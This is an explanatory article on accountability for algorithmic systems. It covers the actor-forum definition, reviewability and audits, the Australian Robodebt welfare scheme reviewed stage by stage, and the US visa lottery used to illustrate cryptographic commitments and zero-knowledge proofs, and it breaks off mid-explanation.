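# Accountability for algorithmic systems: who keeps the records, who tests, and who can act on the result

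## What accountability means and who owes it to whom

Algorithmic accountability means making people and organisations answer for the computer systems they build and use. It matters most where software helps decide something about a person, such as a benefit claim or a job application. Researchers usually speak of an algorithmic system rather than an algorithm, meaning the software together with the people, data and procedures around it. The wider term is useful because an applicant can lose a benefit when a clerk enters the wrong income figure, even if the scoring formula works exactly as its programmers intended.

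Lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and public administration scholars have written about accountability for algorithmic systems, often using different terms for it. In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018 and arranged the 93 most important around one definition of accountability from political science. A lot of later work has used the same definition.

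### Actor and forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to report a count of what they owned, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. Now authorities answer to citizens instead. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) recounts this history and defines accountability in a deliberately narrow way, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an organisation, such as a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition works as well for a company.

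Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor must feel obliged to come forward, although the obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The actor must give the account to a particular forum, so general publicity doesn't count. The actor must also face possible consequences. Some scholars would drop this condition, but Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

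The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often secure redress. An audit office can expose waste but usually cannot stop it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Software auditors are often in the audit office's position because they can find a fault but cannot order its repair.

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum. Suppose a city uses software to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city council is a political forum, and its members may ask whether the policy was worth having. A court is a legal forum and will ask whether statute permitted it. A data protection authority or public auditor is an administrative forum, which checks compliance with prescribed norms. The statisticians who built the model may also answer to a professional forum of their peers. Welfare recipients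 and the groups that speak for them make up a social forum, though Bovens has doubts about this kind because such groups often lack any power to judge or sanction. The five apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, so the city could satisfy its auditors and still lose in court.

People also use "accountable" as praise for an organisation that is open, fair and responsive. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement between actor and forum. One World Trust, a charity, measured the virtue when it scored 30 large global organisations a year on matters such as transparency and complaint handling. An accountability deficit means bad conduct in the first sense and a gap in the controls in the second. A bank with scrupulous staff whom nobody can question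 has a deficit only in the second sense.

Technical researchers tend to treat accountability as a virtue and try to build it into the product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, object that this kind of "accountable AI" replaces a human quality with a software feature. Software cannot appear before a forum in place of its makers and owners. Accountability as a mechanism is also easier to check for, since one can look up whether a regulator has the power to demand a document. But too much of it can lead to the "accountability trap" Bovens describes, in which officials under constant scrutiny become good at meeting the forum's requirements without getting better at their work, and any compulsory test of software runs the same risk.

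### How blame gets lost, and where it lands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that hands important functions to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

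**Many hands.** A large company trains and releases a language model, a small company adapts it for a narrow purpose, and a customer uses it. If the results are biased, the cause could lie in the original data, the adaptation or the use, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Parts of the system may also run as live services on several companies' machines, which makes the cause harder to trace. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a solvable technical problem. Bovens, who found the same problem in government offices, lists four ways for a forum to cope with it. The forum can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, hold its head responsible, hold any member responsible for the whole, or hold each individual responsible for their own part. The first option is the easiest, and the last is the fairest but requires good records of who did what.

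Developers may treat bugs as regrettable but nobody's fault, even though bugs can do grave harm. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examined a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, with deaths and serious injuries. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94 percent. While it performs as promised, its developers can call each missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy then drops, they can call the drop a bug, even if their own negligence caused it.

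Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a part in the death, but it had no intentions. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, whose risk-assessment tool exhibited bias. The company pointed to the mathematical conflict between different definitions of fairness, and to one measure on which no bias appeared. The conflict is real, but somebody still had to choose which definition the tool would satisfy, and a forum would want that choice explained.

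Software companies claim strong property rights in their products and disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of service. In Australia, an applicant could not get information on how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) cites the case as an example of secrecy for commercial reasons.

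Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.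 But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. A presidential commission recommended better control-room design but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

Elish argues that the operators' share of the blame exceeded their share of the control, without claiming that they did nothing wrong. The argument rests on a close reading of a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. It also applies easily to office work, where a caseworker who has four minutes to confirm a computer's recommendation is in a position much like the operators'. An article on AIhub adds that such workers correct the system's errors all day, while the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability.

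### The parties, before, during and after use

When a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, the software company is the developer, which EU law calls the provider. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on other people. Either may employ internal testers to look for faults. An outside auditor may also look for faults, judging the system against stated criteria and reporting the result. A regulator, court, ombudsman or public auditor is an oversight body if it has legal power to demand information or impose consequences. The affected person is the loan applicant, who had no say in how the model was built, chosen or checked.

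Wieringa sorts the actors by role into decision makers, developers and users, where a "user" is the person operating the system, such as a loan officer, not the applicant. Different roles are accountable at different stages. Before the system is used, decision makers settle its purpose and how many errors of each kind are acceptable. In practice, developers make some of these choices by default, because specifications often leave out the balance between error types. Some of the writers in Wieringa's review argue that the more choices developers withhold from users, the more accountable the developers become.

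During use, accountability depends heavily on what the loan officer can do. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot act until the officer consents. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless the officer stops it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts alone, so there is no officer's judgment to examine. After a decision causes harm, people in all three roles may have to account for it, including some who left the project years earlier. A forum may want an account of one component or of the whole system, so Wieringa treats algorithmic accountability as a networked account covering the system's whole life.

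Auditors classify audits by how independent the auditor is of the organisation being examined. In a first-party audit, the organisation's own staff do the testing, as when the software company's engineers test the scoring model. In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer does it, as when the bank tests the software company's model before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider does it, such as a university group that tests the model without either company's money or permission. Insiders generally see more but have more reason to be lenient. The categories are harder to apply when a company chooses and pays an outside firm that the law then describes as independent.

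### One refused loan

People often use five other terms as synonyms for accountability, and one case shows how they differ. A bank refuses a woman a loan. The model gave her a score of 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and the loan officer followed the score. Nobody has yet noticed that a data supplier attached another person's unpaid debt to her file.

*Transparency* means that information is open to view. The bank might publish that it uses a scoring model, what kinds of data go into it and its overall error rate. The woman would learn that software had scored her, but nothing about the debt. No one would have to answer her either, which is why Bovens counts transparency as only a precondition of accountability.

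An *explanation* gives the reasons for a particular output. If the bank tells her that an unpaid debt lowered her score most, she can reply that she has no such debt, so the explanation helps her. But the explanation is accurate, and the model is working properly. In their paper on reviewability, Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems with a decision often begin outside the model, and that explanations leave the affected person to understand and contest the decision.

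*Reviewability* means that people have recorded the technical and organisational steps of the whole decision process well enough for others to assess them. The bank would need to know which supplier sent the debt record, how someone matched it to her file, which version of the model ran, who set the cut-off at 600, and whether the officer could have overridden it. With those records, a reviewer could find the bad match and look for other customers with the same problem. Often nobody thought to keep the records, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Handing over everything does not make a process reviewable, because irrelevant documents can overwhelm a reviewer.

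*Auditability* means that a tester can get the evidence needed to judge the system against a stated criterion, such as that equally creditworthy men and women should be refused at the same rate. To check that criterion, the tester needs thousands of applications and some knowledge of who repaid. The system could pass such an audit even if it wrongly refused a particular applicant.

*Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or bear some other legal penalty, and it might fall on the bank, the software company or the data supplier. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the liable party, who must compensate, from the accountable party, who must answer for what happened. Either duty can exist without the other, so the bank might pay the woman a settlement without explaining anything, or give her a full explanation and owe her no compensation. Under strict liability a court can order compensation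 without proof of fault, and Cooper and colleagues favour it where so many people were involved that fault is hard to trace.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

The answers to the same six questions largely show whether anyone can hold a welfare agency or an AI developer to account.

1. Who keeps the record? Usually it is the actor, who also has the most to lose from a full one.
2. Who tests the system: its makers, its users, a contractor, an independent outsider, or nobody?
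3. Who chooses and pays the tester? An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy.
4. What may the tester see? Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access extends to the internal workings.
5. Who sees the result? It may go to the public, to a regulator, or only to the managers who commissioned the test.
6. Who can act on it, by ordering a repair, awarding compensation or stopping the system?

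## Robodebt: reviewing an automated welfare scheme stage by stage

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, calculated debts that many of them did not owe, and collected the money. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and continued in various forms for four years. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, to find out how this had happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of events.

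Robodebt is a good test of Cobbe and colleagues' reviewability framework, under which an agency keeps records of its whole decision process and not just its software, because most of what went wrong happened outside the software. It is also a hard test, because officials' files contained written legal warnings before the scheme began.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for social security policy and legislation.

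### How averaging created false debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Tax records usually do not show this. Employers had to tell the tax office how much they had paid someone and over what period, but could give the whole financial year as the period. Robodebt's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's income.

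Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the next 13, when she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, until it reaches zero. Because she has no income in the fortnights when she claims, she is due the full A$500. She receives that amount and owes nothing.

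The tax office knows only that her employer paid her A$26,000 that year. Divided by 26, that comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be due 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50, so the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. The alleged debt is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job. But many people on income support have irregular work, and the software averaged their income.

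Before Robodebt, Human Services already checked benefits against tax records. It picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and a compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed payment information. Under Robodebt, the total pay an employer had reported was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. Some recipients had to document earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

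### Judging the process instead of the outcome

Cobbe and colleagues base their framework on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they cannot rely on factually wrong information. They may take advice, but they cannot hand the whole decision to someone else, and they must not even appear biased. They have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions.

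Courts developed these rules for human officials, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly, so the rules also suit software. A reviewer can check which factors the designers chose, what data went in and how staff used the output, mostly without knowing how a model works inside.

The case that ended Robodebt's averaging raised a similar question under Australian law. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Knowing what information the department had relied on and what the statute required was enough to see this, without inspecting the code.

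Cobbe and colleagues say a useful record should be relevant to the people who will ask for an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate in its detail, and comprehensible to its readers. A genuine document can still fall short of this standard. In 2017 Social Services gave an investigator a legal advice that supported averaging and at first held back an older advice that did not. The advice it supplied was relevant and readable, but on its own it gave a false picture of what the department knew.

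The framework has four stages containing twelve steps:

- Commissioning: problem definition, impact assessment and procurement.
- Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training and testing.
- Decision-making: deployment, use and consequences.
- Investigation: audit and disclosure.

Not every step occurs in every system, and people may go back and forth between them.

### Commissioning

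At the *problem definition* stage, managers should record what the system is for, why the agency needs it and what existing process it will replace. Robodebt had such records. In February 2015, Human Services officials sent two ministers a briefing that described the scheme and noted Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on February 20 and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

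By March 3 officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that mentioned neither averaging nor any legal risk. They wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the department assessed income. On March 25 a Cabinet committee approved a package that included the proposal. The package was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its later investigation into six people involved in the scheme. Officials still expected the same number of reviews and nearly the same savings, and the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer relied on averaging.

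An *impact assessment* should record which risks people foresaw, whose advice they took and what they did about it. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The main legal risk was therefore on record, but the effect on recipients was missing because nobody consulted outside groups with an interest in welfare. The Royal Commission also found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the 10 percent penalty, which required proof that a recipient had failed to report income.

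The promised savings also depended on an assumption nobody had examined properly, that hundreds of thousands of mismatches between tax and benefit records meant a similar number of debts. But a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and compliance officers had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the worst files. The Royal Commission recommended that the departments document the assumptions behind such savings. It also wanted officials to attach any legal advice on the need for new legislation to every version of a proposal they circulate to Cabinet ministers or other agencies.

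*Procurement* records include contracts, specifications, acceptance tests and the customer's right to audit its supplier. When parts of Robodebt worked badly, the government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix them. The firm prepared a critical report, but the government never took receipt of it. An outsider with a list of what the firm had agreed to deliver could at least have seen that something was missing.

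### Building the system

Robodebt used no machine learning. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it "was not technically an AI system". People wrote its rules, so a review can skip the *training* step, in which developers record their training data, the methods they tried and the settings they chose. But somebody still had to choose Robodebt's data, transform them and decide whether the results were good enough to use, and those choices need records.

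For *data collection*, the record should show where the data came from and what decisions its collectors made. Cobbe and colleagues point to datasheets, a standard set of questions about how and why a dataset was assembled. A datasheet for Robodebt would have had to state that the employment dates in the tax records could be as broad as a whole year. Anyone who then compared it with the Social Security Act would have seen that the data lacked the information the Act required.

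During *pre-processing*, developers should record the proxies they adopt, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they want to know. Grade point average, for instance, is an imperfect proxy for a student's success. Robodebt used averaged income as its default proxy for fortnightly income. Human Services had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real earnings. The software also sometimes deleted income that a recipient had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

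The record of *testing* should show what the testers measured and why. An obvious test would have been to compare averaged debts with debts calculated from payslips for a sample of recipients. Human Services ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015 but launched the online system without properly evaluating either. Only about 40 percent of recipients in the pilots made contact, so managers could have expected the software to average the income of most people it dealt with. The department also launched the system without testing the response screens with users, which it had left for 2017.

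### Using it on people

*Deployment* records cover operating procedures, staff instructions and plans for supporting the system. Human Services staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to direct people to the website. The department began with a limited release, the last part of which involved around 1,000 recipients, and then started sending 20,000 notices a week.

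At the *use* stage, an agency should record the inputs and outputs of each decision, the software version and what staff did. Cobbe and colleagues insist that it record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from the manual. Under the plan for Robodebt, recipients could correct the tax figures before the software calculated a debt. In practice, many former recipients had moved and never saw the letter. Others logged in and correctly confirmed what an employer had paid them that year, but nobody warned them that the software would average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By January 27, 2017, the department's figures showed averaged debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

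Records of *consequences* cover what follows a decision, including quality checks and effects on the person. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had already agreed to a payment plan when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she then could not afford medical care for her daughter.

By January 2017 Australian newspapers had reported many such cases, including a young man's suicide, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced errors. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, but the scheme grew. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives figures of 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four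 in five came after the failures had become public.

### Investigation

The framework treats an *audit* as part of the decision process, with its own records of why it took place, how the auditors worked, what they found and what changed as a result. Robodebt's most important audit came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, looked into the scheme and its legality.

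Social Services obtained new legal advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. Officials sent the Ombudsman this advice without the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 document and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that opportunity.

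Human Services officials also heavily influenced the text of the Ombudsman's report. A former official readily admitted at the hearings to trying to influence it (InDaily, *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report*, 2022). Louise Macleod, a senior assistant Ombudsman, told the inquiry that Human Services had never given her office several of the documents she was now seeing, including emails that flagged the scheme as potentially illegal (The New Daily, 2023).

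In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but accepted that the scheme's debts were accurate on the available information and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited this finding against every critic. The Royal Commission found that the report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and faulted the acting Ombudsman for not seeking outside legal advice, as The Canberra Times reported.

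Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed each ruling in the individual case but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal to the second level would have made the rulings public, according to another article in The Canberra Times, but the department did not appeal. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted never having read a significant 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

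In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging income from tax data was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft. The Royal Commission later recommended requiring officials who leave legal advice in draft to record that decision and their reasons within three months.

For *disclosure*, an agency should record what it released, to whom, when and on what basis. The Royal Commission recommended that the Ombudsman keep a similar record, a log of all communications with an agency under investigation. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on social security, and that the law require public servants to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman.

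### How it ended, and who answered for it

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that it had no statutory basis for averaging Masterton's income. The department recalculated her debt as zero using other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. At the lawyers' suggestion, it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He concluded in September that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. The government then settled the Amato case, and on November 19 the responsible minister announced an end to debts based solely on tax data.

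A class action began the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the government soon promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, for A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party. The government had promised that the budget package would save A$1.7 billion. In 2026 a funder of the class action appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026).

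Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a former Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. These were administrative findings, made on the balance of probabilities. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister.

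Neither finding went to prosecutors. The anti-corruption body judged that it lacked the admissible evidence for a criminal case, partly because courts could not use key admissions from its own investigation. The government released the sealed chapter the same week, and the Attorney-General told parliament that all the investigations arising from the Royal Commission were complete. In July 2026 a staff member at Services Australia, as Human Services is now called, alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

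### Six kinds of opacity

Cobbe and colleagues list six reasons why outsiders cannot see how a decision was made. Several applied to Robodebt, but hardly any of those were due to complicated technology.

| Kind of opacity | Cause | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone conceals details for commercial reasons | Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, though not for commercial reasons |
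| Illiterate | The audience lacks technical knowledge | Little, since the method was simple division |
| Intrinsic | A model's mathematics does not match human reasoning | None, since there was no machine learning |
| Unwitting | Nobody thinks to record an aspect of the process | No sign that anyone considered the legal basis of the penalty |
| Strategic | Someone deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way | Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice with a false explanation |
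| Inadvertent | Someone presents information badly without meaning to | Debt notices that recipients could not follow, if the department did not intend this |

The category of intentional opacity fits Robodebt only loosely, because Cobbe and colleagues had commercial secrets in mind, whereas the most damaging concealment in Robodebt came from public servants protecting a government policy. But the list shows why work on explaining models, which addresses illiterate and intrinsic opacity, would have done little here. A cryptographic proof that the software had followed its rule would not have helped either, because the rule was unlawful.

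### Would better records have stopped it?

A supporter of reviewability can point to several places where a better record might have changed the outcome. Cabinet ministers would have seen the legal problem in March 2015 if officials had attached the 2014 advice to the proposal. Lawyers for other recipients could have used the tribunal's rulings from 2017 onwards if the tribunal had published them. Comparing averaged debts with real ones during the pilots would have produced an error rate that managers would have found hard to ignore.

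However, people responsible for the scheme did see many of the warnings. The ministers' briefing of February 2015 mentioned the need for legislation. Human Services received the tribunal's rulings, and Social Services received the draft advice of 2018. The Ombudsman's case is the hardest to reconcile with the framework, because the Ombudsman eventually had both the 2014 and the 2017 advice, which contradicted each other, and still accepted the department's account. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, and Human Services persuaded the office to leave it out of its next report.

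Records alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. The legal objection was much the same in 2014 as in 2019, but by 2019 it was before a court that could rule on it, and the government gave up averaging within the year. Records would have helped most if they had gone automatically to someone outside the two departments who could act on them. Attaching legal advice to Cabinet papers and publishing tribunal rulings are meant to achieve this. The government later gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, without which it would have been much harder to establish who had known what.

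Those 958,000 documents also illustrate the risk of overload that Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. The royal commission could handle them because it had a large staff and ten months, which a recipient with a debt notice would not have. Detailed logs also need a lot of storage and threaten privacy, especially that of poor or vulnerable people, and police or intelligence agencies may want to see them. An agency that keeps logs therefore needs to control access to them and record who has looked at them. These controls will matter more as logging becomes a legal duty, which it already is for some systems under EU law.

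Cobbe and colleagues also concede that keeping records does not resolve questions about power, and that transparency achieves little unless somebody can impose control. Robodebt came out of a political drive for savings, and the Royal Commission was dismayed at how far public servants would go to oblige ministers. It doubted that any reform of the public service could prevent a repeat without the support of the government of the day.

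The Royal Commission recommended letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and it asked the government to consider creating a body to audit them. In November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It rejected the proposal, made in the Royal Commission's closing remarks, to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for legislation on how the public service uses automated decisions.

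### A dossier for American agencies

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact (Caputo, 2026). In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a proposal for adapting American administrative law, Caputo argues that government has been in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Complex problems require expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow what the experts do. Three earlier legal settlements each responded by requiring procedures such as written records and published reasons, which accumulated until they too became hard to follow.

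Caputo makes three proposals for agencies that use AI. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system involved in an administrative action, documenting its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when updating the software amounts to changing the rule it applies, which would require the agency to go through a legal process first. Under "deference to audit", judges would check whether the agency had audited its systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise as such. One audit could support many decisions, which should keep the cost of oversight down.

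The dossier resembles the records that Cobbe and colleagues want, with the advantage that it would form part of the official record before a court. In Robodebt, the department replaced an officer's inquiries with automatic averaging, though ministers maintained that nothing had changed. Under a rule like Caputo's, that switch could have triggered a requirement for the department to justify the new method before using it.

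The Australian case makes it look riskier for courts to defer to audits. For more than two years, the government's best defence of Robodebt was the Ombudsman's 2017 report, and a court that deferred to that report would have upheld the scheme. Caputo has in mind audits against fixed technical standards, which it should be harder to persuade an auditor to set aside. Even so, an accuracy standard would have exposed Robodebt only if the auditors had compared its debts with recipients' actual payslips, and a court could have relied on the result only if the department had given the auditors files that weren't misleading.

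## The US visa lottery: proving that a secret procedure followed its rules

The State Department runs the Diversity Visa Lottery, which gives people from countries with little recent migration to the United States a chance at permanent residence (a green card). Winning only gives a person the right to apply for a visa. Nearly half of winners never receive one, so the department draws about 100,000 entries for some 50,000 visas. By law, it must issue the visas "strictly in a random order".

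On May 1, 2011, the department posted the winners for fiscal year 2012. People soon complained that almost all the winners had entered on October 5 or 6, 2010, the first two days of a thirty-day entry period. The department had guaranteed everyone in a region the same chance whatever day they entered, according to a judgment of the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court. The department shut the results page on May 5 and then voided the draw. By then 22,316 people knew they had won, and some had quit their jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too.

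Some of the entrants selected in the first draw sued to keep their places and lost in July 2011. In *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order the State Department "to honor a botched process", because Congress had wanted all 19 million entrants to have an equal chance. The department drew again from the original entries, as it had said it would in its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011).

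The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributes the failure to a new computer program. For years the department had shuffled the entries with a commercial statistics package. In November 2010 its technology office asked a contractor to write a replacement. A coding error made the new program pick winners in the order the entries were numbered, which was roughly the order they arrived, so 98 percent of the winners came from the first two days. The contractor had tested only whether the total number of winners and the number from each region were correct. Nobody involved the department's own independent testers.

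*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the lottery as its main example. The paper, by computer scientists and lawyers, proposes software that can prove it followed its rules, and it addresses suspicion as well as error. Some applicants believe that the US government rigs the draw in favour of its friends, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who take the win as evidence of secret work for the United States. The State Department therefore has good reason to want proof that its draw is honest.

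### Why publishing the code would not settle it

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code of software that makes official decisions is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. Legal scholars had long recommended transparency for such software, and publishing the code is the obvious way to provide it.

Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. If the system uses machine learning, the code contains only the method for deriving a rule from data, not the rule itself. Publishing the code also doesn't show applicants whether officials used it to decide their cases.

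The lottery software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners, and nobody could confirm that the announced list came from a fair run. An official could have rerun the program until a friend won and announced that list, and the code, the entries and the results would all have looked in order.

Many applicants also don't want anyone to know that they applied. The department could publish record numbers instead of names, but then an official could wait until after the draw and assign a winning number to a favoured applicant.

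The department does not need to publish its code and the lottery entries if it can prove the facts that matter while keeping both secret. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how often the law forces people to choose between revealing too much and proving nothing. A tax authority, for example, may have to either publish the warning signs it looks for in tax returns, which cheats would then avoid, or ask the public to trust it.

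### One rule, fixed in advance, for everyone

What Kroll and colleagues want an agency to prove is *procedural regularity*, meaning that it made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case. It has four parts:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
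- No interested party controls any random input.

The idea comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to judge people by general rules rather than rules made for them individually. The agency can meet these conditions without revealing the rule.

### Sealed envelopes and zero-knowledge proofs

A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The agency runs a standard calculation on a file to produce a short string of characters, then publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The string reveals nothing about the file. Later the agency can release the file with an opening key, and anyone can check that they match the string.

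A commitment to a file *m* is *c* = Com(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a random opening key. The calculation has to be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out *m* from *c*, and *binding*, so that nobody can find a different file and key that produce the same *c*. Both kinds of cheating are possible in principle, but they would take far more computing power than anyone has.

A commitment is of little use if the agency never opens it, but opening it reveals the secret. Kroll and colleagues avoid this problem with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced the idea in 1985. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of a woman who proves that she is an adult without giving her name or even her birthday.

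A map puzzle shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose Paula claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and she wants to convince Victor without showing him how. She colours the map and covers every country. Victor picks one border, and Paula uncovers the countries on either side. If they match, she has lied. If they differ, she covers the map again, swaps the colours at random (all the reds become blue, say) and lets Victor pick another border. He only sees two different colours each time, which he expected, so he learns nothing about her solution.

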